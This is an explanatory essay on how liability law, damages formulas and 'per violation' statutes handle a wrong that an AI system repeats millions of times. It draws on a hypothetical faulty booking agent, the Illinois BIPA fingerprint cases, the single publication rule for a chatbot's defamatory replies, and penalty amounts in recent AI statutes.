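# Liability for an act that an AI system repeats millions of times

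## What liability for single acts assumes, and what repetition by software changes

Liability is the legal duty to answer for a wrong, nearly always by paying money. Most of the rules that fix the amount developed around single events, such as a driver hitting a pedestrian or a shop overcharging a customer. An AI system can do the same small wrong to millions of people before anyone notices, because every run of the model follows the same learned policy. Rules for single events then tend to produce either a total near zero, because hardly anyone sues the firm behind the system, or a total that no firm could pay and few judges would order, because a court multiplies a fixed sum by millions. American courts faced this problem before AI, in cases about automatic telephone diallers and other simple machines, and much of the law comes from those cases.

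Tort law lets the victim of an accident or other wrong recover losses from whoever caused them. The payment, called damages, normally equals the loss, so a driver who does $900 of damage to a car door owes $900. For statutory damages, a legislature fixes the amount in advance, and the victim can claim it without proving the size of the loss. This suits wrongs such as eavesdropping, where the loss is real but hard to price. A court or regulator can also order a civil penalty, which falls outside criminal law and goes to the state instead of the victim. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) repeats two American examples from the law professor Paul Ohm: statutory damages of $10,000 for each victim of a wiretap, and a civil penalty of around $40,000 for each child whom a company monitors without parental consent. Both are per-violation rules, which multiply a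 fixed amount by the number of violations to set the total.

Such payments have two main aims. Compensation makes good what the victim lost. Deterrence means that a firm that expects to pay for harm takes more care or does less of the harmful activity. A payment can achieve one aim without the other. For example, a penalty paid to the treasury may deter very well but compensate nobody. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, counts litigation expense as a further effect of any liability system, alongside the number of accidents and the compensation of victims. Estimates that Shavell (2005) collects in *Liability for Accidents* suggest that the system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

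### The booking example

A hypothetical travel firm lets an AI agent, a program that acts without a person approving each step, manage its customers' bookings. A fault makes the agent wrongly cancel three bookings for each of 2 million customers, and each cancellation costs the customer $10.

| Fact | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers affected | 2 million |
| Wrongful cancellations | 6 million |
| Loss per cancellation | $10 |
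| Total harm | $60 million |
| Cost of the fix that the firm did not make | $5 million |
| Chance that the firm has to pay | one in two |
| The firm's assets | $500 million |
| The firm's yearly turnover | $1 billion |
| Statutory damages per violation | $1,000 |

The fix was worth making because it would have prevented $60 million of harm for $5 million, or about 83 cents for each $10 loss. But the customers bear the harm and the firm would have paid for the fix, so whether the firm had a reason to make it depends on what it expected to pay if it didn't.

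### How much the firm should pay

The standard reasoning, which Shavell sets out, starts with an injurer who always pays. Suppose the injurer spends *x* on care, an accident does harm *h*, and the chance of an accident is *r*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *r*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who owes exactly *h* after every accident expects to pay the same total and so chooses that level of care, even though the court needs to know only the harm.

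That result describes strict liability, under which the injurer pays for any harm caused, careful or not. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if they took less care than the court requires. Both rules can produce the right level of care, but they lead to different amounts of activity. Under negligence, an injurer who has met the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so does too much of the activity that causes them. For a firm with a software agent, the amount of activity is the number of bookings it gives the agent. Each extra run costs almost nothing, so only liability limits that number.

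Injurers do not always pay, however. Victims may fail to notice the wrong, or be unable to prove it. The economist Gary Becker built this into the theory of punishment. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treats the chance of catching and convicting an offender, which depends on spending on police and courts, as one thing the public chooses, and the size and form of the punishment as others. What an offender expects to lose is roughly the chance times the size, so a smaller chance calls for a larger sum. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply the idea to damages above the victim's loss. For deterrence, they argue, a court should ordinarily award such extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If the injurer has to pay with probability *p*, and the harm is *H*, the right total is

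*D* = *H* / *p*

because the expected payment, *p* × *D*, then equals *H*.

In the booking example, that gives $60 million ÷ 0.5 = $120 million. The firm has a 50% chance of owing $120 million, so its expected payment is $60 million, which is what the cancellations cost its customers.

Liability of $120 million gives the firm the right incentive even when the court doesn't know what prevention would have cost, and courts seldom do. Any total above $10 million would make the $5 million fix worthwhile, because the firm expects to pay half the total. But suppose the only way to prevent the $60 million of harm had been a human check on every cancellation, at $40 million. The check would be worth buying, but a firm that owed only the harm itself would expect to pay $30 million and would skip it. A firm that owed $120 million would expect to pay $60 million and would buy the check. If the only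 means of prevention had cost $80 million, the same firm would rightly forgo it, because it would cost more than the harm it prevented.

Fully compensating the customers, at $30 each, takes only $60 million, half of the total. Who receives the other half hardly affects deterrence, which depends on how much the firm pays.

The $120 million figure is simplified in two ways. It leaves out the cost of litigation, which Shavell argues the injurer should also bear, since an accident that leads to a lawsuit takes up lawyers' and courts' time in addition to causing harm. It also treats *p* as fixed, although a larger award probably attracts more claimants and a stiffer defence. Neither simplification changes the order of magnitude, which is what matters when the alternatives are thousands or billions of dollars.

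The formula also stops working when the damages exceed what the wrongdoer owns. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem, which he defines as the inability to pay fully for harm done. A firm with assets of $8 million loses $8 million whether the judgment is for $9 million or $9 billion. If that firm had the faulty booking agent, with the same even odds of having to pay and the same $5 million fix, leaving the fault in place would cost it an expected $4 million. That is less than the fix, so the firm would leave the fault in place however high the damages were. The firm in the booking example can pay $120 million. Its $500 million in assets would be too small only if its chance of having to pay fell below 12%, because $60 million ÷ 0.12 is $500 million.

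Software makes it more common for those who cause harm to be unable to pay the damages. Harming 2 million people once took a large organisation, with buildings and payroll funds that a court could seize. A small company can now harm that many people using a rented AI model.

### Four assumptions, and how one model breaks them

The textbook chapter *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability* lists among the assumptions of the simple economic model that injurers are solvent and pay in full, that litigation costs nothing and that nobody has insurance. A rule that sets liability for a single act also relies on assumptions that are usually left unstated because they seem obvious when people do the acts by hand. Of all these assumptions, four matter most here: each act is a separate decision, victims find it worth suing, errors are independent of one another, and the wrongdoer can pay the total.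 A single AI model in wide use can make all four false.

Liability for single acts assumes a separate decision behind each act. A clerk who wrongly cancelled 6 million bookings would have 6 million occasions to stop, and liability for each cancellation would give the clerk a reason to stop each time. The travel firm decides once, when it puts the agent to work, and perhaps again when complaints arrive. In Shavell's model the injurer spends *x* on care every time it engages in the activity, whereas here $5 million buys the fix for any number of bookings. Shavell notes that the basic conclusions hold even if costs do not rise in proportion to activity. A court that looks at one act at a time has more trouble. American judges often test negligence with the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the loss times its size. Against one $10 loss, a $5 million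 precaution looks excessive. It pays for itself only from the 500,000th cancellation onwards, and a judge hearing a single customer's case will not see that unless someone brings up the rest of the 6 million.

Few customers are likely to sue, either. A victim sues when the loss exceeds the cost of suing, and has no reason to count the accidents that a lawsuit would prevent. Shavell shows that the result can be much worse for society. In Shavell's example, the harm is 100, suing costs the victim 200, and care costing 1 would cut the chance of harm from certainty to 1%. Nobody sues, so nobody takes care, and society loses 100. If victims did sue, injurers would take care, and the total cost would be 4, which is 1 for the care plus a 1% chance of losing 300 to the harm and the lawsuit.

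In the booking example each customer has lost $30. Suppose 2,000 of them, one in a thousand, are angry enough to sue anyway, and all of them win. The firm pays 2,000 × $30 = $60,000, which is 0.1% of the harm, and is still $4.94 million better off than if it had made the fix. The usual remedy is the class action, one lawsuit brought by a few people on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Without something like it, tort law in practice does not deter harm that is large in total but small for each person.

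Repetition is a problem even where errors are independent. McKenna and Hartzog borrow a point from a study of very large software systems by Linda Northrop and colleagues, that an operation with a minute chance of error is certain to go wrong if it runs often enough. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a random error each time it makes a booking, and it makes 6 million bookings, the probability of at least one error is 99.8% and the expected number is six. If the agent instead has a flaw that makes it fail in the same way on every booking of a certain kind, and it makes 6 million bookings of that kind, it makes 6 million errors.

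A shared fault also changes the lawsuit, because proving it in one case comes close to proving it in every case. If 6 million unrelated wrongs each had an even chance of leading to a $20 payment, the total would almost surely be within $100,000 of $60 million. If one model committed all of them, the firm would pay either nothing or $120 million. The expected payment is the same, but the risk is far greater. Shavell finds that for an injurer who dislikes risk and has no insurance, the best award is somewhat below the harm, which is a reason to set slightly lower awards here. Such correlated losses are also difficult for insurers to cover.

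The wrongdoer's assets start to matter once a legislature raises damages to make small claims worth bringing. A statute that awards $1,000 for a $10 loss gives one person enough reason to sue. But if a court counts every cancellation as a violation, the total award is 6 million × $1,000 = $6 billion, which is 100 times the harm, 50 times the right total and 12 times the firm's assets. Those assets are gone after 500,000 violations, so the next 5.5 million cost the firm nothing, and if it discovers the fault late, it has no financial reason left to switch the agent off. (The fix also pays for itself at 500,000 violations, but this is a coincidence.) Before the agent's release, the firm would be willing to spend up to $250 million to avoid $60 million of harm, because it faces a 50% chance of losing its $500 million in assets. It might well drop a useful agent instead.

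Under the formula, the right price per act depends on how the claims arrive. If one proceeding covers every cancellation and has an even chance of success, the right price is $10 ÷ 0.5, or $20. A price of $1,000 would be right if one wrong in a hundred led to payment. If the only plaintiffs are the 2,000 who sue alone, each would have to win $30,000, or $10,000 per cancellation, for the firm to pay the full $60 million. The right price for the same act, with the same loss, can therefore be anywhere between $20 and $10,000, and a legislature that writes one number into a statute has to guess how people will sue. The two absurd totals, $60,000 and $6 billion, both arise because the price of an act doesn't match the way the claims reach a court.

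### Whether repetition is more of the same or something different

McKenna and Hartzog, who teach law at UCLA and Boston University, argue that lawmakers use the word "scale" loosely, and they distinguish two meanings. Scale is "more" when the same kind of effect grows with the amount of an activity. In the simplest case, if one act does harm *x*, a thousand acts do harm 1,000*x*. Scale is "different" when new kinds of effect appear past some level. They give the example of vaccination, where herd immunity appears only at a threshold, so a population with 80% of the vaccinations it needs does not have 80% of the protection. They describe four ways in which scale can be different: an activity may begin to affect people who had no part in it, create problems that did not exist in small numbers, upset earlier judgments about its costs and benefits, or change which remedies work.

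On this test the booking example is a case of "more", because the $60 million is the same $10 loss repeated 6 million times. The law's method of charging for that loss fails, but McKenna and Hartzog say explicitly that "different" refers to the effects of the activity and not simply to the legal response. Their fourth category is hard to square with that, since a remedy that stops working is a fact about the response. In *Different Kinds of Differences in Kind*, a review of their article on the legal site Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof (2026) finds the distinction unclear for a similar reason. The number of posts on a social network looks like "more", but perhaps "different" is the better term if the number makes human moderation impossible. Crootof also observes that people who want new law tend to see a difference in kind, while those who don't tend to see one of degree, which is a good reason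 not to rely much on the label.

The underlying question still matters because it determines whether penalties should be calculated by multiplication. Ohm thinks they often shouldn't be. In the essay that McKenna and Hartzog discuss, Ohm objects that penalties proportional to the number of victims are too lenient on giant platforms, whose power grows faster than their user numbers. In the booking example, by contrast, a proportional penalty is fifty times too large. The two are compatible. When each loss is separate and alike, it is fair to treat harm as proportional to the number of acts, and the only difficulty is setting the amount per act, but no fixed amount is right when harm grows faster than the number of acts.

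AI can cause harm greater than the sum of many small losses. McKenna and Hartzog cite an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about arbitrary decisions, such as hiring on irrelevant grounds. One employer's arbitrary criterion does little damage, because people tend to be arbitrary in different ways and a rejected applicant can try the next employer. If all employers use the same algorithm, they reject the same people, and some of those people lose access to a whole line of work. The same could happen in travel if every booking site ran the same faulty agent and the fault affected the same customers each time. A customer who lost a booking on one site would lose the next one elsewhere too, and end up missing a wedding. If one cancellation normally costs a customer $10, the total loss would no longer be $10 times the number of cancellations, and it might fall on relatives who never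 booked anything.

The formula *D* = *H* / *p* still holds, but *H* has to be measured by something other than a count of violations, and nobody has an easy way to do that. McKenna and Hartzog warn of the opposite danger, a failure of recognition, in which lawmakers see that each instance is trivial, treat the whole as a multiple of something trivial, and ignore it. Courts sometimes go further and refuse liability because it would be too large. Under the economic loss rule, a person whose financial loss does not result from injury or property damage generally cannot recover in tort, and the usual defence of the rule is that liability would otherwise become unmanageable. The travel firm's customers have lost only money, so they would probably do better under their contracts or a statute than under the general law of negligence.

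In the plain version of the example, one firm's agent does separate $10 harms, and adding up the claims is the right kind of remedy. McKenna and Hartzog make a similar point about class actions, which they say respond to scale that is "more". In the version where every site uses the same agent, they would look beyond damages to an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An order to repair the agent protects everyone who has yet to book, whereas damages go only to the people who sued.

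## Deciding what counts as one violation

Under a per-violation rule, the number of violations can change the total much more than the penalty for each one. At $1,000 per violation, the travel firm owes $6 billion if each wrongful cancellation counts as a violation, $2 billion if each customer does, and $1,000 if each release of the faulty software does. On the same facts, the largest total is 6 million times the smallest. Raising the penalty to $5,000, as some statutes do for intentional wrongs, only multiplies the total by five. None of these totals is close to $120 million, the amount that would give the firm the right incentive.

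Many statutes forbid an act, using a verb such as "collect" or "disclose", and set a sum for "each violation" without saying what counts as one. Courts then have to decide how many times a company has done that act. Juries do the same in penalty cases, as one did in New Mexico's case against Meta, and so do insurers when they decide how many occurrences a policy covers. A series of Illinois cases, most of them about fingerprint scanners, shows what can go wrong. The scanners are not AI, but they do the same small thing to the same people several times a day.

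### Counting fingerprint scans in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) covers fingerprints, face scans and other measurements of the body that identify a person. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects them. *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) lists the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater.

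The leading case on how to count violations is the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023). Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, which made its staff scan a fingerprint to open their pay stubs and work computers. According to Cothron, the company did not ask for consent until 2018. The dispute over counting began with the time limit for suing. White Castle said that Cothron's claim arose with the first scan after the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act took effect in 2008, so she had sued too late. Cothron replied that every scan gave rise to a new claim, so her claims over recent scans were in time. The court agreed with Cothron by four votes to three.

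The majority relied mainly on the Act's wording. A scanner has to read the finger at every log-in to compare it with the stored copy, so the company "collects" or "captures" the fingerprint each time. White Castle pointed out that the Act requires consent "first", but the majority took that word to govern when the company must get consent, not which scans need it. White Castle's claim that Cothron could have sued in 2008 also weakened its case. The company had taken her fingerprint years before the Act existed, so the claim made sense only if a routine log-in scan was a collection.

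White Castle estimated that damages for a class of up to 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each. The majority answered that courts must apply clear wording even when the result is harsh, and suggested that the legislature revisit the issue. It also adopted a deterrence argument from the federal appeals court that had referred the question: if later violations cost nothing, a company that has already broken the law has little reason to start complying.

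Justice Overstreet, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the harm the Act guards against is a person's loss of control over who has their fingerprint, which happens only once with each company. Further scans of the same finger give the company nothing new. The dissent added that employees would do best to delay suing, since every shift would increase the award. And a company that deliberately sold someone's fingerprint would owe $5,000, while an employer that used it to unlock a computer could owe hundreds or thousands of times as much. The dissenters said companies would still be deterred, because they would owe damages for each new employee and a court could order them to comply. Even a single award of $1,000 per employee would cost White Castle $9.5 million. If each employee had separate claims for collection and disclosure, the total would be between $19 million and $95 million.

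The majority's reading of the verbs is plausible, but the dissent explains the harm better. Its reasoning doesn't apply to every repeated act, though. The five-hundredth scan of a finger does its owner little or no further harm, whereas each cancelled booking costs the customer another $10. Violations should be counted by person if the wrong is like the scans and by act if it is like the bookings.

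The majority did, however, consider damages discretionary, because the Act says that a winning plaintiff "may recover" the fixed sums. It thought a trial judge could set an award that compensated the class and deterred future violations without destroying the business, but it gave no method for choosing the amount. In a case against the railway BNSF, a jury found 45,600 violations, one for each truck driver in the class, and the judge awarded $228 million. The drivers' lawyers argued for three violations per driver, or 136,800 in total, which would have meant $684 million. In June 2023 a federal judge threw out the $228 million award, citing the majority's language on discretion, the National Law Review reported.

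### The change to one recovery per person

In August 2024, the Illinois legislature changed what counts as one violation. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can have "at most, one recovery". A matching provision covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient. Duffy and colleagues point out that a person may still receive a further award for a second method of collection, a second recipient, or a breach of another duty, such as the duty to have a policy for destroying the data. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a federal trial judge applied the amendment in November 2024 and put one worker's maximum recovery at $15,000, with one award under each of three sections of the Act.

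The amendment did not mention lawsuits already under way, and trial judges disagreed about whether it applied to them. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Illinois, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Co.* that it did. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans on entering and leaving the railway's facilities. His claim was worth $7.5 million at $5,000 per scan, but only $5,000 under the amendment. Illinois courts generally apply a procedural change to pending cases and a substantive one only to later conduct. At the hearing, one judge remarked that billions of dollars seemed to depend on which label the court chose, according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

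The Seventh Circuit treated the amendment as procedural. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, explains that the legislature had amended the section on damages and left companies' duties alone. The judges read *Cothron* as deciding when a claim arises, not how many awards a person receives, so they did not think it prevented their ruling. That reading is narrow, because the Illinois Supreme Court had written that violations occur with every scan, and the Act awarded its fixed sums for "each violation". This is why the dissenters in *Cothron* thought it wrong to set the consequences for damages aside. The Seventh Circuit also held that the amendment left the number of violations unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the amendment's words "a single violation".

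*Clay* also strengthened the point about discretion. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a firm that defends companies in these cases, interprets the decision as making $1,000 and $5,000 the maximum a judge can award rather than the minimum. If that is right, the Illinois rule now leaves fairly little room for dispute over the number of violations but lets judges decide how much to award for each, up to those limits.

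Illinois state courts had not settled the question by mid-2026. The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and its prediction binds federal trial courts but not state courts. A Cook County judge appears to have applied the amendment to a pending case in October 2024, according to Nixon Peabody's *BIPA reform bill applies to previously filed cases* (2024). Shook, Hardy & Bacon report that several other state courts had refused to do so. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit holds BIPA damages amendment applies retroactively*, written after *Clay*, notes that no Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question.

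The unit of violation can determine which court hears the case. Federal courts hear most disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and a single $5,000 recovery falls far short. In *Schwartz v. Supply Network, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois kept one such lawsuit in 2024 because it held that the amendment did not apply. After *Clay*, more individual claims probably belong in state court, where *Clay* is not binding.

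Counting people instead of scans greatly reduces what most employers owe. In August 2026, a federal judge cleared the way for a class action against Union Pacific that could include more than 22,000 truck drivers (Bilyk, 2026, *Judge clears tracks for trucker class action against Union Pacific*). At $5,000 per person, 22,000 drivers could claim $110 million. If each had scanned as often as Clay, the per-scan total would have been $165 billion.

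Even if each person counts as one violation, the total is enormous for a consumer product with millions of users. Apple faces a claim of up to $32.5 billion over its Photos app, which uses face recognition to group pictures by person. As many as 6.5 million people in Illinois could seek $5,000 each (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). Apple says it cannot access the data the app uses to compare faces, and that this data is not inherently linked to anyone's name. The Seventh Circuit rejected Apple's appeal against the class action in July 2026.

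### The single publication rule

Printing raised a similar problem long before software, because one decision to print can put the same falsehood in front of many readers. Defamation is the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Traditionally, each communication to another person counted as a separate publication, and the person defamed could sue over each one. In the English case *Duke of Brunswick v. Harmer* (1849), the Duke sent an agent to buy a copy of a 17-year-old newspaper. The court treated the sale as a new publication, so the Duke could sue despite the time limit.

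Most American states now follow the single publication rule, which treats a whole edition as one wrong. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, applies it to any one edition of a book or newspaper, or any one broadcast. The victim can bring only one action for damages over that edition, and that action can cover the harm in every state. The time limit for suing generally runs from the first release, and a new edition restarts it. In *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), New York's highest court extended the rule to a report on a website, even though each visitor downloads a separate copy. England adopted a version of the rule in the Defamation Act 2013, but only for time limits.

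Under this rule, a release gives rise to only one claim however many copies are made, but the damages depend on the harm, which usually grows with the number of readers. A statute that charged $1,000 per release would also count each release once, but the penalty would stay the same however many people read it. American copyright law is closer to such a statute, since it sets statutory damages by the number of works infringed, not the number of copies.

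It is unclear how the rule should apply to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot tells 50,000 users, in separate conversations, that a certain dentist was convicted of fraud. Under the *Restatement*'s general rule, each communication to a third person is a separate publication, and a private conversation with one user fits that description well. The replies may also differ in wording, and no editor has approved any of them. But they all come from one model with one learned error. A web page also reaches its readers one at a time and on request, and the *Restatement* extends the single publication rule to any "similar aggregate communication".

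If each conversation counts separately, the dentist could in theory bring 50,000 claims, and the time limit would hardly matter, because any new reply would start another one. A friend could get such a reply just by typing the question, much as the Duke's agent bought the old newspaper, although the developer would object that the dentist had invited the harm. If the release of the model is the single publication, the dentist can sue only once, for all the harm. But the time limit is often only a year, and it could run out before the dentist hears about the falsehood, because normally only the user sees a chat, whereas anyone can find a newspaper article.

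A workable compromise would treat each version of the model like an edition of a book, so that the dentist brings one lawsuit per version and recovers for the harm from all of that version's conversations. The time limit for suing would start when the dentist could reasonably have found out about the falsehood. If the chatbot repeats it after the dentist complains, those replies should count as a new wrong, because a developer can often block a known falsehood, while a publisher cannot recall printed copies.

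### What each unit rewards

The same penalty per violation gives very different totals depending on what counts as one violation, but a legislature can correct for this by changing the penalty. The table assumes the travel firm's agent had the fault for 30 days.

| Unit | Count | Total at $1,000 per violation | Price per violation for a total of $120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful cancellation | 6 million | $6 billion | $20 |
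| Customer | 2 million | $2 billion | $60 |
| Day | 30 | $30,000 | $4 million |
| Release | 1 | $1,000 | $120 million |

Any of these units would give the right total if the legislature knew the facts in advance. It doesn't, so the important difference between the units is how the total changes with the facts.

If each act counts as one violation, the total penalty rises with the number of acts. At $20 per cancellation, the firm saves money by catching the fault early, fixing it quickly and giving fewer bookings to an agent it has doubts about. This method fits the booking example best, because each act does separate harm. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as one act. To cancel one booking, an agent might look up a record, contact the airline's system, try again twice after a connection fails, and send an email. A court that counted the software's steps could find five violations,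 although the customer lost only one booking.

Counting one violation per person avoids that problem but ignores repetition. Once every customer has lost one booking, the remaining 4 million cancellations add $40 million of harm but don't increase what the firm owes. The firm still has a reason to protect new customers, as the dissenters in *Cothron* said of new employees, but no financial reason to stop harming existing ones. Counting people suits wrongs where the first act does nearly all the damage, such as taking a fingerprint without consent.

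Counting each release as one violation matches the firm's single decision to launch. But further victims after launch don't increase the penalty, so a firm with 100 customers owes as much as one with 100 million, and neither can reduce its penalty by withdrawing the product. Counting by release may also discourage repairs, because an update that fails to remove the fault could count as a second release and a second violation.

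Counting days rewards a quick fix but doesn't reflect how many people are harmed each day. That is a serious weakness for software, which can do a lot of harm in an afternoon. If the agent made all 6 million cancellations in one day, even a charge of $4 million per day would be less than the $5 million cost of the fix. Days are a better unit for a continuing failure with no obvious number of acts, such as leaving a required notice off a website, especially once someone has told the firm about it. If the law already charges the right amount for each act, a daily charge is unnecessary, because the firm pays $20 for every further cancellation while it delays.

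### Drafting the unit

The Illinois Act had been in force for more than 14 years when the state's highest court ruled on how often a company "collects" a fingerprint, and by then some companies had been scanning their employees' fingers for years. A legislature can avoid this by stating in the section on damages what counts as one violation. It should also set separate rules for when the time limit starts, how many lawsuits a person can bring, and how much money is due, all of which the Illinois courts had to work out from the single word "violation". A statute for the travel firm's customers might say that the time limit for each cancellation runs from the day the customer learns of it, that each customer must put all their cancellations into one claim, and that each cancellation adds $20 to the damages.

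The definition of a violation should describe what happens to the person, such as "each booking that a customer loses", not what the machine does. Otherwise the number of violations depends on engineering choices that make no difference to the people harmed. A statute that changes how violations are counted should also specify whether the change covers pending cases. Illinois left this out, and judges issued conflicting rulings for 20 months before *Clay* settled the question for the federal courts.

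Drafters can find most bad units of violation by testing a few cases before the bill passes. If a firm with 10 million victims owes the same as one with 10,000, it owes nothing for the additional victims. If victims can increase their awards by waiting, without suffering further harm, the number of violations is rising faster than the harm. It is also a bad sign if a firm owes less for deliberately selling someone's data than for a month of routine log-ins. And if the total is tolerable only because a judge may award less, neither the firm nor its customers can tell in advance what a violation will cost.

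## Setting the amount for each violation

A statute that defines a violation must also set an amount for each one, and legislatures usually pick a sum far above the typical loss, for practical reasons. The loss from a fingerprint scan or a nuisance call is hard to prove, few of the people affected sue, and those who do need a lawyer. Suppose a customer of the travel firm has lost $30, and a lawyer would spend $5,000 worth of time on the claim, has an even chance of winning, and keeps a third of any award. The case is worth taking only if the award would be at least $30,000, which gives the lawyer an even chance of earning $10,000.

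An award of $30,000 makes the firm pay for the whole harm when only one customer in a thousand sues and wins. The legislature set each award at a thousand times the loss to make up for the customers who would never sue. If a class action joins everyone's claims at $30,000 each, it includes those customers too, and the firm owes 2 million × $30,000 = $60 billion, or 500 times the right total of $120 million.

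The right sum per customer depends on the loss *h*, the share *f* of wronged customers whose claims reach a court, and the chance *w* that those claims succeed:

*s* = *h* / (*f* × *w*)

In one proceeding that covers every customer, *f* is 1 and *w* is one half, so the right sum is $60. A sum of $1,000 is nearly 17 times too high, and would be right only if about 3% of customers ended up collecting. Lawyers don't need a large sum per violation to take a joined case either, since even a tenth of the $120 million total is $12 million.

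A legislature could set one sum for people who sue alone and a much lower one for class actions, but this would give lawyers a reason to file thousands of separate claims at once. A simpler step is to make the losing firm pay the claimant's legal fees on top of the award, so the award no longer has to cover them.

### Five ways to set the amount

The table shows how five alternatives would apply to the travel firm if all claims were joined. *N* is the number of customers, *p* is the firm's chance of having to pay, and *G* is the $5 million it saved by not making the fix.

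| Method | Total owed | Per customer | Total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | *N* × *h* | $30 | $60 million |
| Loss multiplied for the chance of escape | *N* × *h* / *p* | $60 | $120 million |
| The wrongdoer's gain, adjusted for the chance of escape | *G* / *p* | $5 | $10 million |
| A range left to the judge, here $0 to $1,000 | *N* × a sum within the range | $0 to $1,000 | $0 to $2 billion |
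| A falling scale | *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ, where no term exceeds the one before | about $62 on average | $124.9 million |

Tort law ordinarily sets damages at the loss a person can prove. This compensates people exactly but doesn't account for violations that escape liability. It also hardly works for losses with no documented monetary value, such as the loss of control over a fingerprint.

Multiplying the loss corrects for the chance that a firm escapes liability, and it makes a firm that hides its wrongs pay more than one that doesn't. But a court has to estimate that chance after the firm has been caught, when escape probably looks less likely than it was. Mistakes in the estimate are tolerable, though. A court that put the travel firm's chance of having to pay at 25% would award $120 per customer, and one that put it at 80% would award $37.50. Both are much closer to $60 than $1,000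 is.

Taking the wrongdoer's gain avoids having to measure harm, but the firm still profits if the court underestimates the gain. If the court thinks the fix would have cost $4 million, when it would have cost $5 million, it orders the firm to pay $8 million. The firm expected to pay half of that, so it comes out $1 million ahead after doing $60 million of harm. If the court instead underestimated the harm by 20%, the firm would owe $96 million, which is still more than enough to deter it. The gain works better as a minimum, or where the law wants to stop the conduct altogether, since any amount above the gain will then be enough.

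A range lets the judge fit the sum to the case. American copyright law allows $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. But the minimum still applies to every violation, so $750 for each of the travel firm's customers would be $1.5 billion. Without a minimum, the firm could owe anything from nothing to $2 billion, and Illinois employers are in a similar position. A range is only useful if the statute also lists what the judge should consider, including the total.

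The case for a falling scale is that large wrongs are harder to hide. A fault that affects 20 people may never come to light, while one that affects 2 million almost certainly will, so the multiplier should shrink as the number grows. The scale in the table charges $1,000 for each of the first 1,000 customers, $100 for each of the next 99,000, and $60 for everyone after that. (The customers could share the total equally, since the first 1,000 lost no more than the rest.)

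A falling scale can drop too far. Suppose each violation costs 99.99% as much as the one before, starting at $1,000. The total can never exceed $10 million, and by the 50,000th customer, harming one more costs under $7. The drafter has in effect set a cap, probably without meaning to. To avoid this, the lowest amount should be at least the loss divided by the chance of paying, which is $60 here. A falling scale also doesn't suit harms that grow faster than the number of victims, like those Ohm attributes to giant platforms.

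Multiplying the loss is the best of the five methods when losses are as uniform as the travel customers'. If losses vary or have no market price, a range with clear criteria is probably better.

### Amounts in recent AI statutes

American legislators have mostly chosen flat sums and ranges. The table gives the amounts in four laws.

| Law | Amount | Who can sue | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
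| California SB 243 (companion chatbots) | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | Anyone injured by a violation | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 (frontier AI) | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| Texas TRAIGA (certain harmful uses of AI) | $10,000 to $12,000 per curable violation; $80,000 to $200,000 per incurable one; $2,000 to $40,000 per day if it continues | Attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
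| Colorado SB 26-189 (automated decisions) | Up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general | January 1, 2027 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. At least every three hours, the operator must remind a user it knows to be a minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The bill doesn't define one violation. If a child chats for nine hours without a reminder, the operator has missed three reminders, and a court would have to decide whether it owes $3,000 or $1,000. White Castle raised the same problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law has drawn attention for its potential to produce large damage claims. Two features should limit those claims. The claimant must have suffered an "injury in fact" because of the violation, which a missed reminder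 alone may not cause, and the operator pays a winning claimant's lawyer separately, so damages don't have to cover legal fees.

California added to these rules on September 10, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which Lecher (2026) covers in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists section 22602 as the only existing section that the bill amends, so the bill does not change the $1,000 in section 22605. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill as it stood in May, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 "per affected child for each negligent violation", and up to $15,000 if the violation was intentional. That wording multiplies the penalty by both the number of affected children and the number of violations, so two negligent violations that each affected 100,000 children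 could cost an operator up to $1 billion.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, allows a far larger penalty for each violation, up to $1 million, but would probably produce much smaller totals. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A developer that fails to publish its framework has arguably committed one violation, however many people use its models. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue for the year. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), also from 2025, sets a minimum as well as a maximum, with much higher penalties for violations that a company cannot correct.

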